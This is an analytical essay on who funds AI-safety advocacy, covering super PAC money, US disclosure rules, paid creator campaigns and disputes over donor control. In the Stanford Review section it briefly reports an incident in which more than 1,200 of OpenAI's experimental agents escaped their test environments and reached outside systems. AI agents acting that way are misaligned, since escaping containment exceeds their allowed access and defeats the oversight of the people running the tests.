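Much less of this money is clearly EA-linked than the phrase "AI safety" suggests. Guardrails Alliance draws on tech workers and two unions of teachers and professors, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. Neither group has much to do with effective altruism. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn are also not among the top donors listed for the Public First committees.

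The named individual donors are mostly AI researchers. Individuals had given the network's three committees about $4.3 million by the end of September, including $1 million from Dario Amodei and slightly more from Peter Lofgren, an Anthropic researcher. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* describes some of the early donors, including Lofgren and Anthropic's Jan Leike, as linked to effective altruism and the Bay Area's AI safety community. Lofgren and Leike together gave about $1.6 million. People disagree about whether Amodei should be grouped with them.

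Most of the remaining money came through Public First Action, whose donors other than Anthropic are mostly hidden. Anthropic has given it $40 million, and Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that none of this can go to elections. The restriction has limited effect, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for staff and issue campaigns and spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. The EA-linked part of the super PAC spending is therefore at least a couple of million dollars and at most around $26 million, with perhaps a little more through smaller groups. A narrower estimate would require the names of the nonprofit's donors.

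Some effective altruists give to candidates directly. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that Leading the Future's early fundraising had prompted him to give. He didn't want politicians to stay silent for fear of a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity". In response to such donors, Leading the Future said that AI rules will need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should be building a broad coalition.

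The two main networks spent more than a third of their money on one race, in which Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, sought the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. Stan puts Leading the Future's spending against him at over $8.1 million and Public First's support for him at about $15 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In the general election, Leading the Future picked three competitive races and lost them all. The Democrats backed by Public First won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Gage cautions that these results are weak evidence of what either side's money achieved, because Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night.

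These totals exclude the TikTok deals and FLI's television adverts, because neither involved asking people to vote for a candidate. The public record is therefore best for election spending, which least resembles the advocacy in dispute.

### One rule for both sides

The comparison supports a charge of double standards against some critics. Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign, yet donors on his side of the debate were paying mothers on Instagram to praise American AI without naming the sponsor. Someone who objects to FLI's paid creators but not to Build American AI's is objecting to FLI's message, which is legitimate but should be done openly.

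Critics have two reasons to judge philanthropists more strictly than industry. Donors to a charity can usually deduct their gifts from taxable income, so other taxpayers bear part of the cost of FLI's or CAIS's public education, but not of a super PAC's adverts. People also tend to trust charities more than companies. An audience that knows an advert comes from an AI investor can allow for the investor's interest, but may not do the same for a charity whose donor owns shares in Anthropic.

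The second reason applies only if the advert names the company. A viewer who doesn't know that Build American AI paid for a video can't allow for Andreessen's interests any more than for Moskovitz's. The industry's donors also usually have more to gain. Brockman and Andreessen profit if their companies face fewer rules, while a donor to PauseAI can expect no profit if its campaign succeeds. This difference in motive applies to most grants but is much smaller for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and has supported rules that its critics think would suit its business.

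Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts Anthropic in the same category as its opponents. It counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and secretive nonprofits before the midterms, and objects to the whole sum because so few people gave it. On this view, voters should know what a company spends whatever its position on regulation. The view also rules out each side's easiest defence, that it is only responding to the other's spending. Public First's founders set it up to counter Leading the Future, and the donors who followed them may have been right that candidates needed protection, but that doesn't justify keeping some of them anonymous.

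The same goes for paid speech. If creators should say who paid them, then the mothers paid to post for Build American AI broke that rule, as did most of Urban Legend's influencers. So did any teacher or veteran whom People First paid to post for FLI without saying so, and that would be true even if the industry had never hired anyone.

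## Disputed point: whether audiences are told who paid

Defenders of the funding answer accusations of secrecy by pointing to public grant databases. Critics reply that people don't see those databases when they watch a video. Both are right, because "disclosure" can mean three things: a donor publishing its grants, an organisation naming its donors, or a video or article telling its audience who paid for it. Anyone can look up Open Philanthropy's grants to Rational Animations, but a teenager who comes across one of the channel's videos has no reason to do so.

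Published grants mostly help people who study the network, such as Weiss-Blatt, and donor lists help people decide how far to trust an organisation. Only a notice in the video or article itself reaches the people the donor hopes to persuade. The charge that these campaigns mislead the public therefore depends mainly on what audiences see, where US law requires the least disclosure.

### What US law puts on record

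| Type of body | Must the public be able to see its donors? | What it must publish about its payments |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes, the larger ones | Every grant, with the recipient, amount and purpose |
| Charity that raises money from the public | No; the tax authority sees large donors' names but keeps them confidential | Grants above $5,000 to US organisations by name; grants to individuals as totals; grants abroad by region |
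| Donor-advised fund | No | The charity that runs the fund lists its grants, but not whose account each came from |
| Advocacy nonprofit | Usually not, unless someone gave specifically for its election spending | Much the same as a charity, plus its election spending |
| Super PAC | Yes, above $200 | Its spending and the firms it paid |

Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, falls under the strictest of these rules, but the rules apply to the foundation, not the couple. Rich people who give their own money directly, or through an ordinary company, don't have to publish anything. A donor-advised fund can hide a donor's identity even from the group that receives the money.

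The reporting rules for foreign grants matter more here than in most debates about US charities, because ControlAI is British and PauseAI's legal entity is Dutch. A US charity that funds either group can report the region ("Europe"), purpose and amount of the grant without naming the recipient, though it can choose to publish more.

Political Wire's *Super PACs Still Awash in 'Dark Money'* (2026) quotes a report saying that super PACs must identify their contributors, but that these can include nonprofits, trade groups and shell companies that are generally exempt from identifying their own. A super PAC can therefore name a nonprofit as its contributor without revealing who funded the nonprofit. Campaign Legal Center uses "dark money" for groups that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from, and it wants rules that make the money easier to follow. Arizona voters approved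 such a rule in 2022, which requires large political spenders to trace their money back to its original source.

Super PACs report big advertising purchases within a day or two, but for much of the year they report their donors only monthly or quarterly. As *US Midterms 2026* (Sunny K S, 2026) explains, voters can therefore learn which group bought an advert before they learn who funded the group.

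### When somebody pays for an opinion

A company that pays a YouTuber to praise its mattresses has to make sure viewers know about the payment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, sets out this duty in its endorsement guides. If an endorser has a connection to the advertiser that viewers wouldn't expect and that might affect how much they trust the endorsement, the endorser should disclose it clearly, where people will notice it.

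The FTC's endorsement guides are a poor fit for paid warnings about AI. They cover endorsements of products, which they define to include services, brands, companies and industries. A creator who urges viewers to support an AI treaty isn't endorsing any of these. The FTC also has little authority over charities, because the law that created it mainly covers for-profit businesses, and courts protect opinions about public issues more strongly than commercial advertising. The guides would apply more clearly to a paid video recommending a particular book on AI risk, because a book is a product.

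A video praising the American AI industry fits the guides' definition more closely than a video warning about it, so Build American AI's creators may have had a stronger duty to disclose than FLI's. Nobody seems to have tested the question in court.

Election law doesn't require most videos about AI risk to say who paid for them. It requires a "paid for by" notice on adverts that ask people to vote for or against a federal candidate, and on broadcast adverts that name a candidate shortly before an election, and most of these videos do neither. Even when a campaign pays an influencer to endorse a candidate, the federal rules generally cover only adverts that someone pays a platform to show, not posts on the influencer's own account.

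US broadcasters must tell viewers who paid for an advert, whether it sells cars or promotes a law, so the local stations in North Carolina that ran FLI's adverts had to identify the sponsor. No equivalent broadcasting rule applied to a teacher who was paid to give the same message on TikTok.

YouTube's own policy requires creators to tick a box if a video contains a paid product placement, sponsorship or endorsement, and YouTube then shows "Includes paid promotion" for the first few seconds. The policy is broader than the FTC's guides because it also covers sponsors promoting a message. But the label doesn't name the sponsor, and YouTube relies mostly on creators to tick the box. It is also unclear what a channel should do about a grant that pays its animators for two years without being tied to any one video.

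### One gift from donor to viewer

Suppose a donor wants to spend $200,000 on videos about the dangers of AI without attracting attention. She puts the money into a donor-advised fund, which sends it to a US charity. The fund's public tax return lists the grant among thousands of others but doesn't connect it to her, though the charity may know her name.

The charity then hires a marketing agency. Its tax return must name its five highest-paid contractors that received more than $100,000, so the agency may appear there, perhaps a year and a half later, with a description such as "media services". The agency pays forty creators $4,000 each and keeps the rest. The creators don't appear in any public tax return. If a creator says "this video is sponsored", viewers know that somebody paid. If the creator also names the charity, viewers can look up its mission and leaders, but they still can't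 find out who the donor is unless the charity chooses to say.

A viewer could have traced the same gift to its source in a few minutes if a private foundation had made the grant, the charity had listed the foundation as a donor, and each creator had named the charity on screen. Both versions are probably legal, so how much the public learns depends mostly on what donors and recipients choose to disclose.

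### What funders and recipients disclose in practice

The big EA-linked funders publish more about their grants than the law requires, but with some important gaps. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, built a searchable database with the recipient, date, amount and purpose of each grant it lists. The database leaves out some grants and most contracts, and a donor who wants particular videos may well buy them by contract, as Open Philanthropy did with Kurzgesagt.

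The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes the results of each funding round, naming both the recipient of each grant and the individual donor behind it, usually Jaan Tallinn. Tax returns rarely show both. FLI describes its grant programmes on its website and openly discusses Vitalik Buterin's gift, but much less information is available about what it paid agencies or individual creators.

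Funders who are open about their grants don't always answer questions from the press. Coefficient declined to comment for the *Washington Post* article on sponsored creators, which *The Philadelphia Inquirer* reprinted, and Tallinn did not respond.

Practice varies more among the groups and creators who receive the money:

| Case | How much is on public record | What the audience learned |
|---|---|---|
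| NBC report on OpenAI's critics, by a Tarbell fellow | Tarbell lists its donors, including FLI | NBC told readers about the tie to FLI |
| Transformer | It names its main funder, Coefficient | Readers can find the tie on its site |
| FLI's Digital Media Accelerator | FLI publishes the terms | Creators must disclose FLI's support |
| Frame Fellowship | Its announcement names no donors | Viewers can't learn from it who paid for the training |
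| Humans First | No published loan agreement or list of donors | Organisers confirmed the loan when reporters asked |
| Build American AI's paid posts | Most of its donors are hidden | Two creators labelled their posts as adverts but didn't name the advertiser |

The newsrooms did best, probably because journalists already have a habit of declaring conflicts of interest. The *Post* article itself disclosed the newspaper's content partnership with OpenAI in one short sentence, right after reporting an accusation by an OpenAI executive. A disclosure placed there gives readers the information when it is useful, which a page of donors elsewhere on a website can't do.

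The evidence is weaker for creators. FLI's rule for its accelerator is a good one, but it doesn't show what appeared on screen in each project. A fair test would be to check every funded video for a spoken, written or platform notice and record whether it named the sponsor. Even that would miss the worst cases, which are secret deals that no one has discovered. The six cases in the table are likewise biased towards deals that somebody disclosed or a reporter exposed.

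Naming the immediate payer can also leave out who funds that payer. ControlAI's sponsorship of SciShow is public, and both ControlAI's founder and the show's host, Hank Green, discussed it with the *Post*, but few viewers could say who funds ControlAI. On the blog fromjason.xyz, a critic of Green's AI videos makes a complaint about balance, which naming a sponsor would not address. He writes that viewers wouldn't know from the videos that many people consider such warnings about AI a strategy for regulatory capture.

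Conservative critics want disclosure to extend beyond the immediate funder. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, objected that organisations that warn about AI have backers allied with Anthropic. At the extreme, every article by a funded journalist would have to list the investments of its donors' donors, and few people would read the list. A reasonable compromise is to name the immediate funder every time, and to mention a major donor's financial interest when the article is about that interest. For example, a journalist whose salary depends on Coefficient should mention Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic in an article comparing Anthropic's safety with OpenAI's, but needn't do so in an article about deepfakes in schools.

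### Public First Action's hidden donors

Public First Action, the advocacy nonprofit behind the largest super PAC network supporting stricter AI rules, obeyed the law, but voters still could not find out who paid. By April 2026 it had given its three super PACs at least $5.5 million, Transformer calculated from their filings. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, whose names are not public.

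For about two months, the public didn't know about the condition either. Bloomberg, *The Washington Post* and Transformer itself had all written as if Anthropic's money would pay for election campaigning. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic revealed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer thought the confusion had probably helped Public First Action, whose only donor on record was Anthropic, because politicians and other donors wrongly believed that a very rich company was funding its election campaigns.

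Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, as a matter of general policy. Its spokesman said that Americans want AI safeguards and accused opponents of regulation of trying to buy the election. Neither point explains why the donors should be anonymous. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had openly given $500,000 to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

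Later filings show how much the network came to depend on it. The table gives figures in millions of dollars, up to 30 September 2026, from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

| Super PAC | Total raised | From Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (supports Democrats) | 20.74 | 15.40 |
| Defending Our Values PAC (supports Republicans) | 8.41 | 7.94 |
| Public First (both parties) | 4.91 | 1.00 |
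| Sum | 34.06 | 24.34 |

The total raised counts some money twice, because the Public First super PAC passed $4.35 million to the other two. Without those transfers, the network had raised $29.71 million, and the share from Public First Action was

24.34 ÷ 29.71 ≈ 82%.

None of this money should have come from Anthropic. When Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million in July, it said that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence any federal, state or local election. So the amount from unnamed donors had more than quadrupled since April. Citation Needed describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder, which may be true of the nonprofit but can't be true of the super PACs if Public First Action kept to that condition.

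Anthropic's gifts do, however, raise the amount the group may spend on elections. An advocacy nonprofit must not make election work its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election work must be less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it may also spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections.

Cohen is right that the arrangement is common. Issue One, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, examined the four main super PACs allied with the parties' leaders in Congress. More than a quarter of the $714.6 million they had raised came from affiliated nonprofits that don't name their donors, and both Republican and Democratic groups took such money. But Public First's super PACs got about 82% of their money this way, so they relied far more on hidden donors than the party groups did.

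The nonprofit itself has raised even more money from undisclosed donors. At the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised over $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that only $20 million of this came from Anthropic. If the total includes gifts made directly to the super PACs, the public can identify the donors of perhaps $4 million of the remaining $60 million or so.

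Some of the hidden donors may work for AI companies and fear retaliation, as some of PauseAI UK's donors do, but that can't be the whole explanation, because some employees of those companies gave openly. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists a Google DeepMind employee who gave $250,000 to the Public First super PAC in her own name, and a smaller donor from OpenAI. An employee of Meta, which has spent heavily against state AI bills, gave $50,000 to each of the other two super PACs.

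Voters may not learn who funded a political advert until after they have voted, even when the donations are disclosed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC on 4 May, and several other Anthropic employees gave large sums in early June. On 12 June the super PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was supporting Alex Bores in New York's 23 June primary. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026), the filing that revealed Amodei's gift became public on 15 July. The adverts for Bores named the PAC that paid for them, but voters wouldn't have learned until three weeks after the primary that Amodei had donated to one of that PAC's funders.

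In another primary, the network paid for election work through an existing political group. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* describes how Public First's use of the Latino Victory Fund kept the source of the money hidden until voting was over. The fund had other advantages in a district where 40% of people are Latino, including experience in getting supporters to the polls, so hiding the source may not have been the purpose.

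On 3 December, super PACs filed reports covering the last weeks of the campaign. Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* as saying that these reports revealed many previously hidden moves but not all the donors behind them. Further reports of this kind can't solve the problem in the case of Public First Action, because they can name the nonprofit without naming its donors.

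The comparison with the other side is embarrassing for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among its AI policy issues. Leading the Future, the main industry-backed super PAC, named all its donors, as Transformer pointed out. Its record still has problems, given Build American AI's hidden donors and the complaint about payments through shell companies. But voters could more easily find out who was funding the largest campaign against Bores than who was funding the campaign for him.

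Transformer acknowledges that openness about AI models and openness about political donations have different purposes. Outsiders inspect a model to find out whether it is dangerous, while voters look at donors to judge whose interests a candidate may serve. Someone could consistently care more about openness in AI models. Still, Public First Action asks companies to accept scrutiny they would rather avoid, and it could publish its large donors' names without waiting for a change in the law.

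### The offer to Sabine Hossenfelder

Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist with a popular YouTube channel, released a video on 5 September 2026 about being offered money to tell her viewers that AI will kill them. According to Huxiu's summary of her account, a lobbying firm that would not say who was funding it offered her a high fee. The script was already written and specified the papers she should cite, the warnings she should repeat and the fear she should show on camera. She could change very little of it. She turned the offer down.

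Huxiu names neither the firm nor its client, so no organisation has had a specific accusation to answer. It also reports that the offer left no further money trail. If the firm kept its client secret, Hossenfelder couldn't have named the payer.

Hossenfelder's story is believable. Agencies do send creators scripts on AI policy, as they did for Build American AI's campaign, and she had nothing obvious to gain from inventing a similar offer from the other side. She also said that people pay for both frightening and optimistic messages about AI. But her story can't show that an effective altruist donor was involved. A publisher or film company promoting a work about AI catastrophe might also pay for such a video. FLI's accelerator is a poor match for the offer because FLI identifies itself to applicants and requires them to disclose its support. However, FLI has also worked through an outside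 agency.

Huxiu draws a much broader conclusion, that many of the fears people encounter online were funded for a purpose from the start. One rejected offer is weak evidence for that. Hossenfelder also said that creators don't disclose most such deals. An established YouTuber probably knows what agencies offer, but she can't easily know what hundreds of other creators did with their offers. The original email or a draft contract would be much better evidence, particularly if it included a clause about keeping the payment secret.

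If she had accepted, YouTube's policy would have required her to tick the box for paid promotion, and her viewers would have seen a label with no name on it. She could not have told them who the client was, so declining is the proper response to an agency that hides its client.

### Whether naming the sponsor changes minds

Hiding a sponsor matters more if knowing who paid would have changed how people reacted. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), the political scientists Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed participants an election attack advert from an outside group and told some of them about the group's donors. They found that people may discount such an advert when they know more about the financial interests behind it.

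*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, by Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler (2015), compared attack adverts from candidates with those from unfamiliar groups. The groups' adverts worked better, perhaps because viewers had no reason to distrust a group they had never heard of, but telling viewers about the donors removed much of that advantage. Campaigners of every kind therefore have a motive to use a pleasant, unfamiliar name, such as "Public First" or "Build American AI".

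Research on commercial sponsorship supports the same conclusion. Martin Eisend and colleagues (2020) combined the results of 61 papers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*. Disclosure made people more likely to recognise the content as advertising, made them more resistant to it, and lowered their opinion of the brand and the source.

But a notice only informs people who see it. In *Going Native*, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans (2016) showed 242 people a paid article designed to look like news, with labels that varied in wording and position. Fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. Plain words such as "sponsored" or "advertising" worked better than vaguer ones, and labels in the middle or at the bottom of the article worked better than those at the top, which people tended to skip.

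A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a video persuades 4 in every 100 viewers, and would persuade only 2 in every 100 if they all knew who had paid for it. If 10% of viewers notice the label, the average is

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8

in every 100, almost the same as with no label at all. If 80% notice, it falls to 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4. A sponsor can therefore comply with every rule about labels and lose hardly any of the benefit of being unknown. A creator who says the sponsor's name aloud gives up much more of it.

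These experiments used election attacks and product promotion, so they are only a rough guide to warnings about AI. The effect of naming a funder probably depends on who the funder is. "Paid for by investors in OpenAI" gives viewers an obvious reason for doubt. "Paid for by a charity that campaigns for AI safety" might make some viewers trust the message more, particularly if they already dislike technology companies. Adding that the charity's largest donor had invested in Anthropic could reduce that trust. Effective altruist donors who believe their motives are good have less to fear from a notice that mentions only the charity than an AI investor has from being identified, so they have less excuse for leaving it out.

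## Disputed point: whether donors control the message

Viewers can know who paid for a video without knowing whether the money changed its message. Critics often assume it did. Recipients usually reply that nobody told them what to say, which can be true even when donors have a lot of influence.

### Four kinds of influence

A donor can dictate content, for instance by supplying a script or requiring approval of a text before publication. A donor can also set the topic and leave the rest to the recipient. Many donors choose people who already agree with them and let them speak freely. Recipients may also keep an opinion to themselves, without any hint from the donor, because they want another grant.

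| Kind of influence | Evidence that would show it | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dictating content | A script, a donor's edits, or a contract giving the donor final approval | The scripted offer to Sabine Hossenfelder, from an unknown client; Build American AI's sample script, on the industry's side |
| Conditions on topic | Application rules or contracts | The Frame Fellowship's 60% rule; the list of subjects for Tarbell's story grants; FLI's contest about its director's essay |
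| Choosing people who agree | Applicants' earlier views, compared with who got the money | Probably most grants |
| Self-censorship | Abandoned drafts, confidential interviews, changes in what people say after a grant | None on record |

No EA-linked donor is known to have scripted a grantee's message. Tarbell's rules keep donors away from its journalists' copy, but Transformer's reporting is better evidence of independence than those rules. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, yet Transformer reported that Public First Action was concealing most of its donors and, in another article, pressed Humans First about the loan from CAIS. A donor who controlled the publication would probably have stopped both articles. However, neither article questioned the belief behind Coefficient's grants that advanced AI is dangerous.

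Choosing a topic can come close to choosing the message. FLI's judges rewarded contest entries that showed an understanding of *Keep the Future Human*, so anyone who thought the essay was wrong had little reason to enter. Coefficient's staff did more than set a topic when they helped shape Kairos's strategy, though Kairos mostly trains people and rarely addresses the public.

The lack of known cases of self-censorship is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because people who keep quiet leave no record of it. Geoffrey Irving's signature on the statement against Anthropic is a good counterexample, but he is a chief scientist whom his employer would struggle to replace, and a junior researcher whose grant ends in three months has more to lose. An anonymous survey could ask recipients whether they had ever withheld criticism of a funder or of a company in which the funder had invested.

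### The *Stanford Review*'s investigation

In October 2026 the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, accused effective altruists of coordinating the push for an AI slowdown. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, described a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown imposed by the government. Much of the evidence concerns *Pacing the Frontier*, the July open letter from employees of AI companies. The argument has roughly five steps:

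1. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise the letter.
2. Guidelight's leaders and Encode's donors have ties to effective altruism.
3. Effective altruists therefore directed the two nonprofits.
4. Through the nonprofits, they directed the letter.
5. The letter belonged to a larger plan, which also exploited a security incident at OpenAI and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

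The organisers openly acknowledged the nonprofits' "organizational support". Some of the nonprofits do have ties to effective altruism. Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Hedley also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient. Encode publicly lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters.

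Other links that Wang draws are guilt by association. Wang notes that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but Bankman-Fried's giving ended in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley arrived. The case against Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, is even weaker. Adler used to work at the Roots of Progress Institute, and Wang calls its founder a fellow effective altruist. But the institute exists to promote technological progress, so having worked there is weak evidence that Adler wants to slow technology down.

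Wang also connects Adler to Anthropic through a donation to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which got most of its money from Public First Action. But Anthropic had barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's gifts on elections, so that money should not have reached the super PAC. Adler has also repeated other researchers' fears about Anthropic to a reporter, which an ally would be unlikely to do.

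There is no comparable evidence that effective altruists directed the nonprofits, or that the nonprofits directed the letter. Shared backgrounds are common in a small field. If, for illustration, 80% of American nonprofits working on advanced AI had a leader or donor with some tie to the movement, two picked at random would both have one 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), without any coordination. The same method would tie the *Stanford Review* to the AI industry, since Peter Thiel, who founded the newspaper as a student in 1987, later co-founded the software company Palantir, but that wouldn't show that Thiel had anything to do with the article.

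Wang also overstates what the letter asked for by describing it as a call for the government to slow AI development. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make pacing possible. It doesn't ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Zvi Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, would have gone further and been more explicit about the threat to human life, but he admired the wording because it left room for people who weren't ready to call for intervention now. The organisers seem to have worded the letter to suit the people they hoped would sign it.

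Those people also didn't depend on the donors for their pay. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the day it came out, 867 of them named, according to the copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). They worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they included chief executives and chief scientists. OpenAI, whose president helps fund the main super PAC network against strict regulation, said in a statement quoted by thezvi that at some point "the world will need to pace the rate" of AI progress. An EA-linked nonprofit could help these people publish a shared opinion, but it had little power to make them adopt one.

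The alleged larger plan began with an event no donor arranged. On 21 July, OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped their test environments and gained access to outside systems. Two days later, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. The letter followed on 28 July.

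Wang notes that Anthropic ranks second among the sources of Lieu's campaign money and first among Obernolte's. Companies can't give directly to federal candidates, so these rankings count gifts from employees and company political committees. Lieu and Obernolte led the House's bipartisan task force on AI in 2024. AI companies have a reason to cultivate lawmakers who specialise in AI, and those lawmakers are likely to respond first when something goes wrong.

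Collecting more than a thousand signatures takes preparation, so someone may have begun work on the letter before the incident. That wouldn't mean the incident was part of the plan, since campaigners often prepare something in advance and publish it when the news makes it timely.

Evidence for the missing steps would include messages between a donor and the organisers, a grant made specifically for the letter, or a draft with a donor's edits. Guidelight's donor list would also help, because Wang ties Guidelight to the movement through its leaders' careers and political donations, which don't show who funds its work.

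### Coxon's resignation and the publicity firm

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. The next day, he told Axios that he had been at the company for four months and had left two months before any of his shares would vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but his accusation that OpenAI was gambling with people's lives could lower their value.

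Coxon clearly planned the announcement. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that sceptics found the *Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, and that three AI policy accounts had shared the post within 15 minutes. The blogger attributes the timing to a press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees not to publish it before a set time. Critics have also alleged that money flowed to safety advocates through fellowships. The blogger found less evidence for this, though nobody seemed to have answered the allegation.

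Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the extinction warnings are badly exaggerated but that Coxon was sincere. He calls the episode "opportunistic media coordination" and rejects the idea of a mass political campaign. He suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups about his plans beforehand and asked them to spread the post, but he offers this only as a guess. He doubts there was a grand plan mainly because nobody, including Coxon, knew the post would reach so many people. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that many similar earlier warnings had not spread like this, although the donors and advocacy groups were already active.

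On 24 September, Pirate Wires reported, citing unnamed sources, that Coxon's interviews were being booked by DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety advocates as clients. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, reposted the outlet's summary on a conservative forum. According to the summary, one source with direct knowledge said that DEY. had also booked Nate Soares of MIRI in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. Pirate Wires contrasted this with Coxon's insistence that he wasn't working with any third-party organisation.

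The denial and the bookings may both be true. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within a day, and he appeared on Fox News's *Special Report* on 9 September, as Shea (2026) reported in *Researcher who departed AI role over fears of racing into extinction*. That much sudden attention is a good reason to accept help with interview requests, and he may have made the denial before he had any. Pirate Wires' summary doesn't give his exact words, when he said them or when DEY. started helping him, so readers can't judge from it whether he lied.

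The claim about Soares matters more, because DEY. could have planned his interviews around the resignation only if somebody had told the firm about it beforehand. Even so, this would be ordinary work for a publicist. An older staff page, DEY.'s *LEADERSHIP*, describes one director's job as working with authors and publishers to get media coverage and contacts with influencers. Soares had published a book about the dangers of AI a year earlier, and a good publicist would try to get an author on television when his subject was about to be in the news.

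Sincere people can use professional help with publicity, which mainly affects how many people hear a message. People who leave a powerful company often hire a lawyer before they speak, and few listeners conclude that the lawyer invented the complaint. What Coxon gave up and whether informed people confirmed what he said are better evidence of his sincerity. He gave up his Anthropic shares, and Fortune (2026) reported that two people still working at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of his account. Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill everyone.

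A publicity firm could hardly have arranged that support from inside Anthropic while the company was preparing to go public. But the support confirms only that people at Anthropic hold the belief, which could still be wrong. Coxon also told Axios that he feared Anthropic would compromise safety to outlast its competitors but had not seen it do so, a detail that someone reading from a campaign's script would probably have left out.

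The help would be deceptive if Coxon denied an existing arrangement, or if the firm wrote posts that he presented as his own. It would be worse if someone had paid him to resign. He would also mislead people if an advocacy group paid for the bookings and he let audiences think he was acting alone.

DEY.'s invoices would therefore be better evidence about donor control than its client list. If Coxon paid the firm, or it worked for free, donors may have had no part in his interviews. If an advocacy group paid out of a grant from Coefficient or FLI, donors' money helped to spread his warning, and audiences should have known. But that wouldn't show that a donor chose the warning or even knew about it.

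### Disagreement among the recipients

The groups that receive this funding want different things, which suggests that no single group of donors controls the message. MIRI and PauseAI want an international halt, while Encode supported a letter that stopped short of asking for a pause. Epoch AI, which Coefficient funds, says it doesn't lobby or advocate for any policy. Its *Our funding* page shows that it has also done paid work for Anthropic and xAI.

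Recipients also disagree about AI companies. METR needs the companies' cooperation to test their unreleased models, while CAIS organised a public statement calling Anthropic unsafe. They disagree about tactics too. PauseAI marches in the street, while MIRI leaves protests to others. People who share Coxon's fears also disagree with him about the remedy. He wrote that the world might need a temporary ban on making AI models more capable. Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but, as paddo points out, Amodei's own plan ruled out halting training.

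Effective altruism may also be losing influence over the field it helped build. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, an essay on the movement's forum, says that AI safety has become its own field with independent institutions, and that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruist groups on university campuses. This weakens the claim that the movement directs everyone who warns about AI. It matters less to donor control, since researchers who have never called themselves effective altruists may still depend on Coefficient for their salaries.

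Critics could reply that a clever donor would fund both moderates and radicals, because the radicals make the moderates look reasonable. But the large donors have left PauseAI short of money, which they probably wouldn't have done if it were a useful part of such a plan.

Disagreements among the funded groups also partly match those among their donors. Tallinn, who wants AI training to pause, backed the Center for AI Policy. Coefficient prefers research, and FLI pays for adverts and videos that put public pressure on AI companies. This pattern fits well with each donor choosing people who share its views, but it is weak evidence that a single donor controls the message.

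### How choosing recipients narrows a debate

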